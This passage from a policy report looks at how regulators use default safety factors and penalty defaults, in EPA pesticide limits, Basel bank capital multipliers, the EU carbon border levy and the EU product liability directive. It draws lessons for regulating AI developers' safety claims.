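The EPA has often reduced the tenfold factor, but a penalty default should lapse in most cases once regulators have the data, and there is some evidence that this one did. By 2000, an internal committee had usually recommended the full tenfold factor where there were both data gaps and signs that the young were more sensitive, a smaller factor where there were only data gaps, and no extra factor where there was neither. A toxicologist whom GAO hired to check three high-risk pesticides found the EPA's conclusions reasonable. Naidenko, however, calls the record a missed opportunity, and the academic experts whom GAO interviewed in 2013, unlike the industry experts, were surprised at how often the EPA had reduced the factor.

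The Act lists incomplete data as one of the reasons for the factor. This counts against Naidenko's objection that, outside the organophosphates, the EPA kept the factor mostly because the data were uncertain and not because it had found a danger to children.

The frequency of exemptions can't show who is right. That would require knowing how often children were harmed by pesticides whose factor the EPA had removed, which none of these reviews measures. The counts also leave out pesticide uses that companies gave up. By April 2000 the EPA had reassessed 3,471 residue limits under the Act and had cancelled 1,257 of them with the manufacturer's agreement before finishing a risk assessment. Some of those uses had already ended, but manufacturers chose not to defend others, so the law may have had effects that the counts don't include.

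GAO was more critical of who made the decisions. The pesticide office decided on exemptions by itself, and the EPA's children's health office had no part in any of the 412. The pesticide office said it avoided the agency's slower process for joint decisions because it publishes more than 10,000 notices a year related to residue limits and has to meet legal deadlines. An AI regulator that let developers apply for exemptions would face similar pressure if new models arrived every few weeks.

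The presumption has at least made the EPA explain itself. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Epa*, a 2011 case about the insecticide dichlorvos, a federal appeals court held that the agency had not explained why a factor below ten would protect children. The EPA then conceded that its earlier shorthand "hid rather than elucidated its reasoning" and issued a longer explanation, but kept its factor of 3.

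Watnick and Beaumont found that courts have usually accepted the EPA's technical judgement. They think this may change now that the Supreme Court has ended the doctrine of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Political support for the factor is also uncertain. Watnick had hoped that the Trump administration's 2025 report on children's health would lead the EPA to apply the factor more strictly, but she told the Zicklin School of Business (2026), in *What A Zicklin Prof’s Research Taught Us*, that the report warns against strong protective action. She also thinks it hints that the EPA should consider food production costs when setting limits, which the 1996 Act rules out for most pesticides.

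### Replacing a default with data

In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered how good the evidence must be before a regulator gives up a default. It supported the EPA's use of defaults but asked the agency to explain each one and to state its criteria for departing from it. Its committee could not agree on what the criteria should be. Some members wanted to keep a cautious default until there was strong evidence against it, while others wanted the EPA to use whichever assumption had the best scientific support.

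The EPA faced this question soon afterwards with chloroform, which forms when waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine and causes tumours in rats and mice at high doses. By default, the EPA assumes that every dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, in proportion to its size, so its health goal for chloroform in drinking water was zero. But research suggested that chloroform causes tumours by killing cells, which the body then rapidly replaces. If so, a dose too small to kill cells would add no risk. In March 1998 the EPA accepted this argument and proposed a goal of 300 micrograms per litre. In December it went back to zero, saying it needed more time for consultation.

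An industry group sued the EPA, and in 2000 a federal appeals court struck down its goal of zero in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA*. The law required the agency to use the best available science, which the EPA had already said pointed to a threshold. Caution alone could not justify keeping a default that the agency no longer believed. In 2006 the EPA set the goal at 70 micrograms per liter. This was about a quarter of its 1998 proposal because of another default: the agency now assumed that drinking water accounts for 20 percent of people's exposure to chloroform, rather than 80 percent. The practical effect was small because the enforceable limit for this group of chemicals did not change. A similar dispute is now under way over formaldehyde, for which the EPA proposed in December 2025 to replace the no-safe-dose assumption with a threshold.

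In 2005 the EPA changed its cancer guidelines so that assessors would start with the available data and use a default only if they needed one. The National Research Council objected in *Science and Decisions* (2009) and recommended keeping the default unless an alternative was clearly superior, meaning clearly more plausible. If assessors have to weigh mixed evidence afresh each time, a company that can pay for more studies and experts can keep the question open for years. Requiring clear superiority prevents this, but it also means assessors sometimes keep an assumption that is probably wrong.

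The EPA's treatment of pyrethroids, a large group of insecticides, shows how a default can be removed in steps. The agency divided the tenfold factor for children into two parts of about 3 each. One covered the possibility that a given amount in the body harms a child more than an adult, and the other that children's bodies absorb or clear the chemical differently. In 2011 the EPA removed the first part because it had enough data on how pyrethroids affect nerves, but it kept the second, as National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* describes. The EPA's *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* then concluded from new data that the second part could also be removed. Whether or not the EPA was right to remove them, each part addressed a specific unknown, and companies could see which studies would help resolve it.

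In 2016, an EPA assessment of the pesticide chlorpyrifos used the full tenfold factor, following a policy for all organophosphates that was based on uncertainty about damage to children's developing brains. In 2017, the agency refused a petition to ban chlorpyrifos from food and defended a factor of 1. It relied on an unpublished study by the manufacturer that compared how strongly the pesticide blocks a particular enzyme in young and adult rats. The study may well have been sound, as the EPA said, but it didn't resolve the uncertainty about brain development.

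In *League of United Latin Am. Citizens v. Regan* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could keep its residue limits for chlorpyrifos only if it found them safe for infants and children, which it had not done. The agency then withdrew all the limits, but another appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2023. Chervenak (2025) reports in *Incorrect & Pernicious* that chlorpyrifos is now legal on eleven food crops. An AI developer could make the same kind of mismatched case by citing a test that used only beginners as evidence that its safeguards can withstand skilled attackers.

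### Multiplying cautious assumptions

The main criticism of these factors is Nichols and Zeckhauser's point that caution compounds. Simple statistics show by how much.

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent quantities, each lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ. An assessor who wants to be 95 percent sure of not underestimating each quantity uses a value whose logarithm is 1.645σ above the middle of its curve. Multiplying the quantities adds their logarithms, so the assessor's estimate is 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above the middle of the combined curve. But independent errors partly cancel, so the combined curve has a standard deviation of only √3 × σ, or 1.732σ. The estimate is therefore 4.935 ÷ 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the middle, at about the 99.8th percentile, and its chance of being too low is about 1 in 450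 rather than the intended 1 in 20.

The effect on the limit is larger than it appears from those percentages. If each of three factors has a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10, an assessor who uses 10 for each divides the animal dose by 1,000. Dividing by 54 (10 to the power √3) would be enough to be 95 percent sure about the combined result, so the limit is more than 18 times as strict as the assessor intended. With two factors, the assessor divides by 100 when 26 would be enough.

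This is a strong argument against adding factors without looking at the total, but it depends on each factor of ten being a 95th percentile. If each covers only 80 percent of chemicals, three together cover about 93 percent, which few people would call extreme. There is also less compounding, or none, if the quantities rise and fall together, because the errors then don't cancel. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) argues that the usual factors were meant to be adequate, not worst cases, and that such calculations depend heavily on the assumed distributions.

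Optimism compounds in the same way. A developer might estimate the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the chance that someone tries to misuse its model, the chance that the safeguards fail and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it took each figure from the 30th percentile of its own uncertainty, a mild bias, the product would fall at about the 18th percentile. The remedy for both errors is to estimate the whole distribution and choose the level of caution once, at the end, as a treasury can with Flyvbjerg's budget curves.

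### Defaults that may not be cautious enough

Defenders of the factors deny that they are excessive. Naidenko notes that research over the past two decades suggests people can differ in their sensitivity to some chemicals by more than a factor of ten, a point the National Research Council made in 2009. For those chemicals, the tenfold factor meant to protect sensitive people does not protect all of them.

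The starting dose may also cause harm that the study missed. If 20 animals receive a dose and none shows harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 50 animals, it could be as high as 6 percent. A small study is therefore more likely to miss harm and give a higher "harmless" dose, which rewards companies for weak tests. Many assessors now fit a curve to all the results, find the dose that harms a set share of animals (often 10 percent), and start from the lower end of the uncertainty range around that dose. With this method, a small study gives a wider range and usually a stricter limit. Evaluations of AI models have the same problem, because a developer that searches less hard for dangerous abilities will tend to find fewer.

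Regulators can also change the permitted exposure by starting from a different study, so a rule that fixes only the safety factors does not fully determine the result. For the herbicide metolachlor, the EPA had long started from a dog study with a harmless dose of 9.7 milligrams per kilogram a day. In 2019 it proposed using an older rat study instead, with a harmless dose of 26 milligrams. Naidenko points out that this would raise the permitted exposure 2.7-fold, while the children's factor stayed at 1 throughout.

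Toxicologists mostly test chemicals one at a time, but people are exposed to many at once. The 1996 Act requires the EPA to assess combined exposure to pesticides that harm the body in the same way, but by 2000 the agency had not completed any such assessment. *Dispelling urban myths* rejects the argument that the usual factor of 100 is large enough to cover mixtures too, because differences between species and among humans may already take up the whole factor. The European Commission has considered adding a separate factor for mixtures to REACH, in a revision it had planned to propose in 2025 but did not publish that year.

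*Science and Decisions* criticized agencies for often leaving unstudied chemicals out of their risk calculations, which in effect assumes zero risk, the least cautious default possible. No multiplier can correct this, because any multiple of zero is zero. Similarly, if an AI developer's report omits a way its model could do harm, multiplying the reported risks by ten will not account for it. The regulator would need a separate rule for omissions, such as a list of dangers that every report must cover and an assumed risk for each one a report leaves out.

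## Bank capital: regulators' multipliers on banks' own risk models

Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses, and have multiplied the result by at least three. Capital here is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. This multiplier is the closest precedent for a default adjustment to AI developers' safety claims. Like an AI developer, a bank calculates its own risk with methods that outsiders can't easily reproduce, and it saves money if the figure is low. Toxicologists seldom find out whether a limit was right, but banks record their trading gains and losses every day, so researchers have been able to check which way the banks' figures were wrong.

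### The factor of three

Banks measure trading risk as *value at risk*, the amount that losses on a set of investments should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred.

The Basle (now Basel) Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, set out the capital rule in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). Banks had to calculate value at risk every day at the 99% level, for price moves over ten trading days. They then had to hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's figure and three times the average of the last 60 business days. An average of $10 million therefore normally meant $30 million of capital.

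Many banks thought three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor. The Committee replied that a daily estimate had to be turned into a cushion against losses over a much longer period. It also pointed out that extreme price moves are more common than the usual bell curve implies, that volatility can change abruptly, that traders change their positions during the day, and that banks value complex options with simplified formulas. These weaknesses would affect an honest bank's models too, so the factor of three is a safety margin. The Committee called it appropriate and reasonable but published no calculation that leads to three rather than two or four.

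Later that year, the Basle Committee (1996) looked at estimates for the actual portfolios of several major banks and found that capital requirements based on the models, even after tripling, were generally lower than those under the standard formula for banks without a model. Banks therefore still had a reason to build models, though some had said the factor would remove it.

No bank could get the factor below three, however good its record, which made the rule harsher than a default adjustment with an exemption.

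### Additions for a poor record

A bank's record could raise the factor but not lower it. Under the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count "exceptions", the days on which the bank lost more than its one-day value at risk, over the last 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model should produce two or three.

| Exceptions in 250 trading days | Addition to the factor of 3 | Capital if the average figure is $10m | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
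|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | $30m | not applicable |
| 5 | 0.40 | $34m | 10.8% |
| 6 | 0.50 | $35m | 4.1% |
| 7 | 0.65 | $36.5m | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.75 | $37.5m | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.85 | $38.5m | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | $40m | 0.03% |

A bank with an average figure of $10 million thus needs $30 million after three exceptions and $36.5 million after seven.

The additions correct for bias. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's figure covers losses on only 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a bell curve, the loss at the 99% level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98% level, so the factor has to rise by 14%, from 3 to about 3.4. The Committee warned that the true correction could be larger, because extreme losses are more common in real trading than a bell curve implies.

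If a bank has five to nine exceptions, the regulator applies the addition unless the bank proves that its model is fundamentally sound. The bank might do this by showing that the exceptions came from a burst of volatility that nearly every model missed. If they happened because an overseas office misreported its positions, the addition should stand. With ten or more exceptions, the addition is automatic in all but the most extraordinary circumstances.

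Even with 250 results a year, supervisors can easily misjudge a model. A model that has exceptions twice as often as it should will still have four or fewer in 44% of years. At three times the expected rate, the figure is 13%. Supervisors could catch more bad models by acting at three exceptions, but 46% of accurate models would also fail.

The Basel Committee has since replaced value at risk in this calculation with the average loss beyond a cut-off and reduced the basic factor to 1.5. Backtesting remains, and the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now also covers tests of individual trading desks.

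### The output floor

From 2007, a further agreement, Basel II, let banks use their own models for loans too. The main input is the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower will fail to meet its obligations within the next year. A lower estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold.

In 2017 the Committee agreed on an *output floor*, which stops a bank's total requirement from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the formulas give $100 million, a bank whose own models give $60 million needs $72.5 million, and one whose models give $80 million needs $80 million. The floor therefore prevents a bank from using its models to cut its requirement more than 27.5% below the formulas' result. A fixed multiplier sets no such limit, because a bank that halves its reported risk halves its requirement, however large the multiplier is.

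EU law is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 to the full 72.5% in 2030. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has set January 2027 as its starting date. American regulators proposed their own version of the new Basel rules in 2023 but did not adopt it. But a 2010 law already makes the largest American banks calculate their capital both ways and meet the stricter result.

The floor limits large understatements but can miss moderate ones. In the German data described below, the average *risk weight* (the share of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement) was 49% for loans under banks' models and 61.6% for loans under the standard formula. The first figure is about 80% of the second. If the two groups of loans were comparable, a floor of 72.5% would not have applied, even though banks were underestimating defaults. A floor also requires a standard formula that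 doesn't depend on the firm's own estimate, and AI has no agreed formula of this kind.

### Banks that reported too little risk

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of 1,603 banks adopted models for loans, but these were the largest and held about half of the loans in the sample. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and others whose requirement did not. It reported a probability of default for both. Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan of each kind, so both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year.

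Banks' estimates of the same company's probability of default in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when the estimate affected the bank's capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. Banks underestimated defaults on the loans for which their models determined the capital required. They put the average probability of default for these loans at 1.8%, but 2.1 to 3.0% of the borrowers defaulted each year. For the other loans, the average estimate was 2.6%, and 1.9 to 2.6% defaulted. If banks had used the actual default rates for the loans under their models, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

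The banks also charged more interest on the loans whose risk they had underestimated, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. This looks like shading, though estimates did not change significantly when an existing loan moved to the model-based rules. Instead, the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. The estimates were most wrong where a low figure saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues conclude that the new incentives made the models perform worse, and they do not allege fraud or explicit manipulation.

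Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used data that American regulators collect on large loans shared by several banks, including each bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. They compared fifteen banks' estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013, using the median estimate for each loan as a benchmark instead of waiting for defaults. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where there is less public information and banks have more discretion.

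Their method shows that banks disagreed in a self-serving direction, but it can't show which banks were right, because the median estimate could be too low or too high. A cautious bank might also hold more capital and make higher risk estimates. Plosser and Santos tested for this by following each bank over time, and still found that when a bank's capital fell, its estimates fell relative to other banks' estimates.

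For trading, the main study is *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017), which used 497 quarterly observations of value at risk and exceptions at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter however much risk it takes, because riskier trading should also raise its reported value at risk. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that affected all of them at once.

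One way banks may understate their risk is through their choice of modelling methods. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital tend to choose less conservative methods, for example in how they simulate price changes and how much past data they use. A bank can therefore report a low risk figure without entering a false number, which makes deliberate understatement hard to prove.

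### Banks that reported too much risk

Other studies of trading found the opposite. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined daily results from six large American banks between January 1998 and March 2000. Each bank should have had about five exceptions in 500 days, but only one had more than three. At four of the banks, average value at risk ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss the bank actually exceeded on one day in a hundred.

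Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found an even more lopsided record at the six largest Canadian banks, which had two exceptions over 7,354 trading days when 74 were expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79%.

Part of this excess comes from how banks counted their losses. They often included fees and commissions in their daily trading results, although value at risk covers only changes in the value of their investments. Suppose a bank has a value at risk of $10 million, loses $10.5 million on its investments, but earns $1 million in fees. It then records a loss of $9.5 million and no exception. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on results that included such income, and that this could let a flawed model pass.

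The studies that found banks overstating their risk mostly cover different periods from those that found banks understating it. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) followed five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007 their average figures were roughly twice the loss they should have matched, and during the crisis all five had too many exceptions. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the figures were too high again after the crisis. Most of these banks estimated risk from past price changes, using about three years of data on average, so their figures rose slowly when markets became dangerous. The earlier American banks had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly all their exceptions between August and October 1998, around Russia's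 debt default. Some of those losses were far larger than the reported figure.

Models that adjust slowly explain much of the swing between calm and crisis, but not why banks that had lost capital did worse than others in the same quarter. Incentives probably made the understatement of risk worse, based on evidence from Begley and colleagues.

### How far the multiplier explains these errors

Simone Manganelli of the European Central Bank suggested that supervisors cause banks to overstate risk by punishing only understatement (Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*). The additions do punish only understatement, but they are too small to justify so much overstatement. By the Committee's own probabilities, a bank with an accurate model can expect an average factor of about 3.05 instead of the minimum of 3, so exceptions that occur by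 chance add less than 2% to its capital. Even the maximum factor of 4 adds only a third, whereas a bank that overstates its risk by 60% to avoid exceptions is certain to add 60%.

Banks may have wanted to avoid a supervisor's attention more than the extra capital. Padding their risk estimates was fairly cheap, since the trading requirement averaged only 4.1% of core capital for the banks Begley and colleagues studied in 2008. The other causes researchers propose are unrelated to penalties. Pérignon and colleagues, for instance, think banks underestimated how much gains in one business would offset losses in another.

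The additions to the multiplier remove the gain from understating risk modestly, but not from understating it grossly. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $10 million and its results follow a bell curve. If it reports $8 million, it should expect about eight exceptions a year. Its multiplier would then rise to 3.75 and its required capital would be $30 million, the same as if it had reported accurately. If it reports $5 million, it should expect about 30 exceptions, but the multiplier stops at 4, so its required capital would be only $20 million. To deter gross understatement, supervisors need their other powers, such as forbidding the bank to use its model.

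The penalty also comes late, so a bank that is short of capital saves money now and faces the higher factor only after exceptions have accumulated, perhaps when raising capital has become easier. After the fifth exception, it has less to lose from further ones because it is already under closer supervision. Begley and colleagues found that banks just over this threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. The tendency of exceptions to cluster in bad markets is unlikely to explain such a jump exactly where the penalties begin.

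The basic factor of three is a less likely cause. It was the same for every bank, so it can't explain why those with less capital underreported more. Banks also underreported risk on loans, where no such factor applied and, as Plosser and Santos note, there was no set penalty for a poor model. But a factor of three triples the capital a bank saves with each dollar of risk it leaves out, so it may have increased the temptation to underreport. Researchers would have to compare similar banks under different factors to find out, and none of these studies does that.

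### Daily results in a common unit

Supervisors can calculate an addition to each bank's multiplier because all banks report a potential loss in money, at the same confidence level and over the same period, and because markets produce about 250 daily results a year to compare it with. An AI developer's rating of "low" gives no figure for results to exceed, so regulators can't count exceptions to it. Even if two developers reported a probability of catastrophe, they might define catastrophe differently, and there would be too few catastrophes to test either figure.

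Comparing rival estimates is easier to copy because it doesn't require outcome data. But there have to be several estimates of the same risk, and AI developers mostly report on their own models. A regulator could have several outside teams independently assess one model, then compare their estimates with the developer's.

Regulators could also backtest developers on frequent events, such as how many times a month users get past a model's safeguards. The banks' record shows why regulators should not rely too much on such a test. From 2002 to 2006, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied had 0.09 exceptions a quarter, about a seventh of the number expected from an accurate model. A regulator who rewarded good records would have lowered the factor for nearly all of these banks just before exceptions rose to 1.52 a quarter in 2007 to 2009.

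## Rules that assume the worst when evidence is missing: the EU carbon levy and product liability

A bank can lower its capital requirement by reporting less risk, because the supervisor multiplies whatever figure the bank supplies. Two European Union rules prevent companies from gaining this way. Importers of steel and some other goods who lack verified emissions data pay a carbon charge based on an official figure, regardless of the emissions they claim. Under a new Product Liability Directive, courts can presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence. In both cases the company can avoid the unfavourable assumption by producing evidence.

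### Penalty defaults in contract law

Both rules resemble the penalty defaults that Ayres and Gertner proposed in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party would not want. The usual view at the time was that courts should choose whatever term most parties would have agreed to.

Besides the miller's crankshaft, they gave an example from American sales law. If a contract leaves out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one. If it leaves out the quantity, the court generally treats the quantity as zero and enforces nothing. Hardly anyone signs a contract to buy nothing, so zero is a terrible guess about what the parties wanted. But the rule gets them to write the quantity down, which takes them almost no effort, while a court would struggle to work it out years later.

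The carbon levy's default values combine a best guess with a penalty. The guess should be close to the truth, while the penalty only has to be harsh enough to make people produce the evidence.

### The carbon levy's default values

Steelmakers in the EU need an emission allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they release, though they still get many allowances free. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a matching charge on imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have owed this charge since January 2026 and pay it by buying certificates, which cost about €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the first half of 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*.

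An importer can declare the actual emissions from making the goods if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise it has to use the default value for that product and country. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2621 sets these values and adds a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The mark-up for fertilisers is lower. S&P Global reported that the Commission had planned to start at 30%.

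Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), a Norwegian database's page on the regulation, reproduces the Commission's reasons. The mark-up accounts for plants that pollute more than their country's average. The Commission did not trust the data on individual foreign plants, so it based the mark-up on how far plants inside the EU differ from the EU average. If the Commission has no reliable data for a country's product, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions.

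On this account the mark-up is a safety margin. The law firm O'Melveny says it is also meant to encourage companies to collect accurate data, which makes it a penalty too. The two purposes could justify mark-ups of different sizes. A safety margin should depend on how much foreign plants vary, which may well be more than European ones do, while a penalty should depend on what verification costs.

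Some default values may also allow twice for dirtier-than-average plants. According to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, officials replaced some of the original values with the 90th percentile of the emissions that importers had reported. They did this where there were more than 30 data points, the country had over 3% of the import market, and the new value was higher than the old one. The mark-up for dirtier-than-average plants is then added to a figure already well above average.

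### Which steelmakers will pay for verification

For a tonne of hot-rolled steel coil from India, the default value is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 4.71 with the 2026 mark-up. The importer gets a deduction to match the free allowances that EU steelmakers still receive. The formula in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) multiplies a benchmark, here 1.37 tonnes, by a factor that falls from 97.5% in 2026 to zero by 2034. With a further correction factor assumed to be 1, the deduction is 1.34 tonnes, which leaves 3.37 tonnes to pay for. At €75 a tonne, the charge is €253.

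The table compares three hypothetical Indian producers that use blast furnaces. For simplicity, they get the same deduction whether or not they verify. The last column assumes certificates still cost €75 in 2028.

| Actual emissions per tonne of steel | Charge with verified data, 2026 | Charge on the default value, 2026 | Saving from verification, 2026 | Saving from verification, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
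| 2.5 tonnes | €87 | €253 | €166 | €230 |
| 4.5 tonnes | €237 | €253 | €16 | €80 |
| 5.5 tonnes | €312 | €253 | −€59 | €5 |

The cleanest producer will almost certainly pay for verification. The second producer's emissions are above the Indian default before the mark-up, but the mark-up gives it a reason to verify too. In 2026, the dirtiest producer pays €59 a tonne less using the default value than it would on its true emissions. By 2028, verifying would save it €5 a tonne, so it would verify only if verification cost less than that.

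More generally, verification pays when *p* × (*d* × (1 + *m*) − *e*) is greater than *c*, where *p* is the certificate price, *d* the default value, *m* the mark-up, *e* the producer's actual emissions and *c* the cost of verification per tonne of steel. Small exporters are at a disadvantage because *c* falls as volume rises. If an audit costs €50,000, the second producer has to sell about 3,200 tonnes a year to the EU before its 2026 savings cover the cost.

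Suppose the EU instead multiplied every importer's unverified claim by 1.1. If the dirtiest producer claimed emissions of 2.5 tonnes, its importer would pay on 2.75 tonnes, or €106. The cleanest producer's importer would pay the same amount on a truthful claim of 2.5 tonnes. Under the default value, the two importers pay different amounts because only the cleanest producer can prove its claim. The default value also gives neither producer a reason to understate its emissions, unless it thinks it can fool the verifier.

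In 2026, the default value still undercharges the dirtiest producers, although the Commission's stated aim is never to underestimate emissions. In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (2023), Cicala, Hémous and Olsen proposed setting the default at the average emissions of firms that have not verified theirs. As cleaner firms verified and left this group, the average would rise, giving more firms a reason to verify. The EU's default values don't adjust this way, though the Commission has to revise them by December 2027.

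Even the adjusting version has a drawback. Cicala and colleagues modelled steel trade between Brazil and the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and estimated that a well-designed scheme would achieve nearly three quarters of the benefit of a global carbon tax. But in their model, if any foreign firm could join, the scheme would do slightly worse than an ordinary border charge, because dirtier firms would expand to supply the markets that cleaner exporters had left.

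### Objections from exporters and early evidence

Exporters and traders object to the size of the charges. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* describes a shipload of Indian coil sold to an Italian buyer in December 2025 for about €430 a tonne. At a certificate price of €80, the default value would add €270 a tonne. For Indonesian coil, with a default emissions value of 9.05 tonnes, it would add €617, well over the price of the Indian steel.

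The default values can also be far too high for particular plants. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM benchmarks show high costs on defaults* puts emissions for coil that Turkish mills make from scrap at about 0.9 tonnes. The 2026 default for semi-finished Turkish steel is 2.54 tonnes, even though that steel has had less processing. A penalty default should work this way, provided that the Turkish mills can get their lower figure verified.

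That may be difficult. Verifiers need a full year of data, so they can't check 2026 emissions until 2027. Shanghai Metals Market found that by the end of June 2026, only three of the EU's national accreditation bodies had begun taking applications from verifiers outside the EU. The European Commission (2026) didn't publish its guidance for verifiers until 24 August. A Chinese consultant told the market news service McCloskey, in a report carried by EUROMETAL, that steelmakers in China could break national security rules by giving foreign verifiers unrestricted access. An exporter who can't find a verifier, or can't let one in, pays the same as one who is hiding emissions. The Commission cited the shortage of verifiers as one reason for phasing in the mark-up.

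Official default values can also be wrong. On 29 July 2026, Shanghai Metals Market explained that the EU had set default values for some Taiwanese stainless steel close to Indonesia's because Taiwan processes so much Indonesian steel. According to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026), the EU published a correction two days later and attributed errors in Taiwan's stainless steel values to transcription mistakes. Officials had compiled the tables in a hurry to meet the January deadline. The correction applied retroactively, but exporters had already been planning around the wrong figures for seven months.

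It is too early to know how many importers will use default values for 2026. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand them in (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Before the charge began, European traders guessed that default values might be used for as much as 80% of imported emissions.

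The trial period from October 2023 to the end of 2025, when importers had to report emissions but paid nothing, looks more encouraging. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) found that the share of imports reported with actual values was about 8 to 11% at first and 53% by the second quarter of 2025. For consignments over 1,000 tonnes, it rose from between 25 and 31% to more than 90%. However, nobody had to verify these figures, and most of the increase came in the third quarter of 2024, when the EU stopped letting importers choose default values freely. The increase is therefore evidence that importers can get numbers from their suppliers when the law requires it, but not that a financial penalty makes them do so.

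The Commission also cites a study of Indian steel exporters. Exporters with emissions near or below the EU average raised their prices by 2 to 3% without losing sales, while high-emission exporters' prices fell by about 9%. Buyers may have begun to favour cleaner suppliers before the charge started.

Demand for verifiers will probably grow, because EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to extend the levy to 417 more products from 2028 (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*).

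An AI regulator could copy the levy's structure by assigning a fixed risk to any system whose developer has no verified evidence. But it would have no average to start from, as the levy does with emissions from Indian steel, so it would have to choose the figure mainly for its effect on developers. It would also have to make sure that enough qualified reviewers were available before the rule took effect.

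### When a court presumes a defect

The second rule, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026. It covers software, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as the legal news service DataGuidance notes. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

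A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The manufacturer usually has most of the evidence. If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The court then makes a presumption in any of these situations:

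| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
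| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect, but shows that it is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Only the first of these is a clear penalty default. According to the preamble, in a text from the Council of the EU, it is meant to give manufacturers an incentive to disclose. The last one helps claimants even when the manufacturer has disclosed everything. It lowers the standard of proof because the technology is hard to understand, and the preamble gives machine learning as an example.

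The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. It can also dispute whether the claimant really faces excessive difficulty.

### A claim over an AI heating controller

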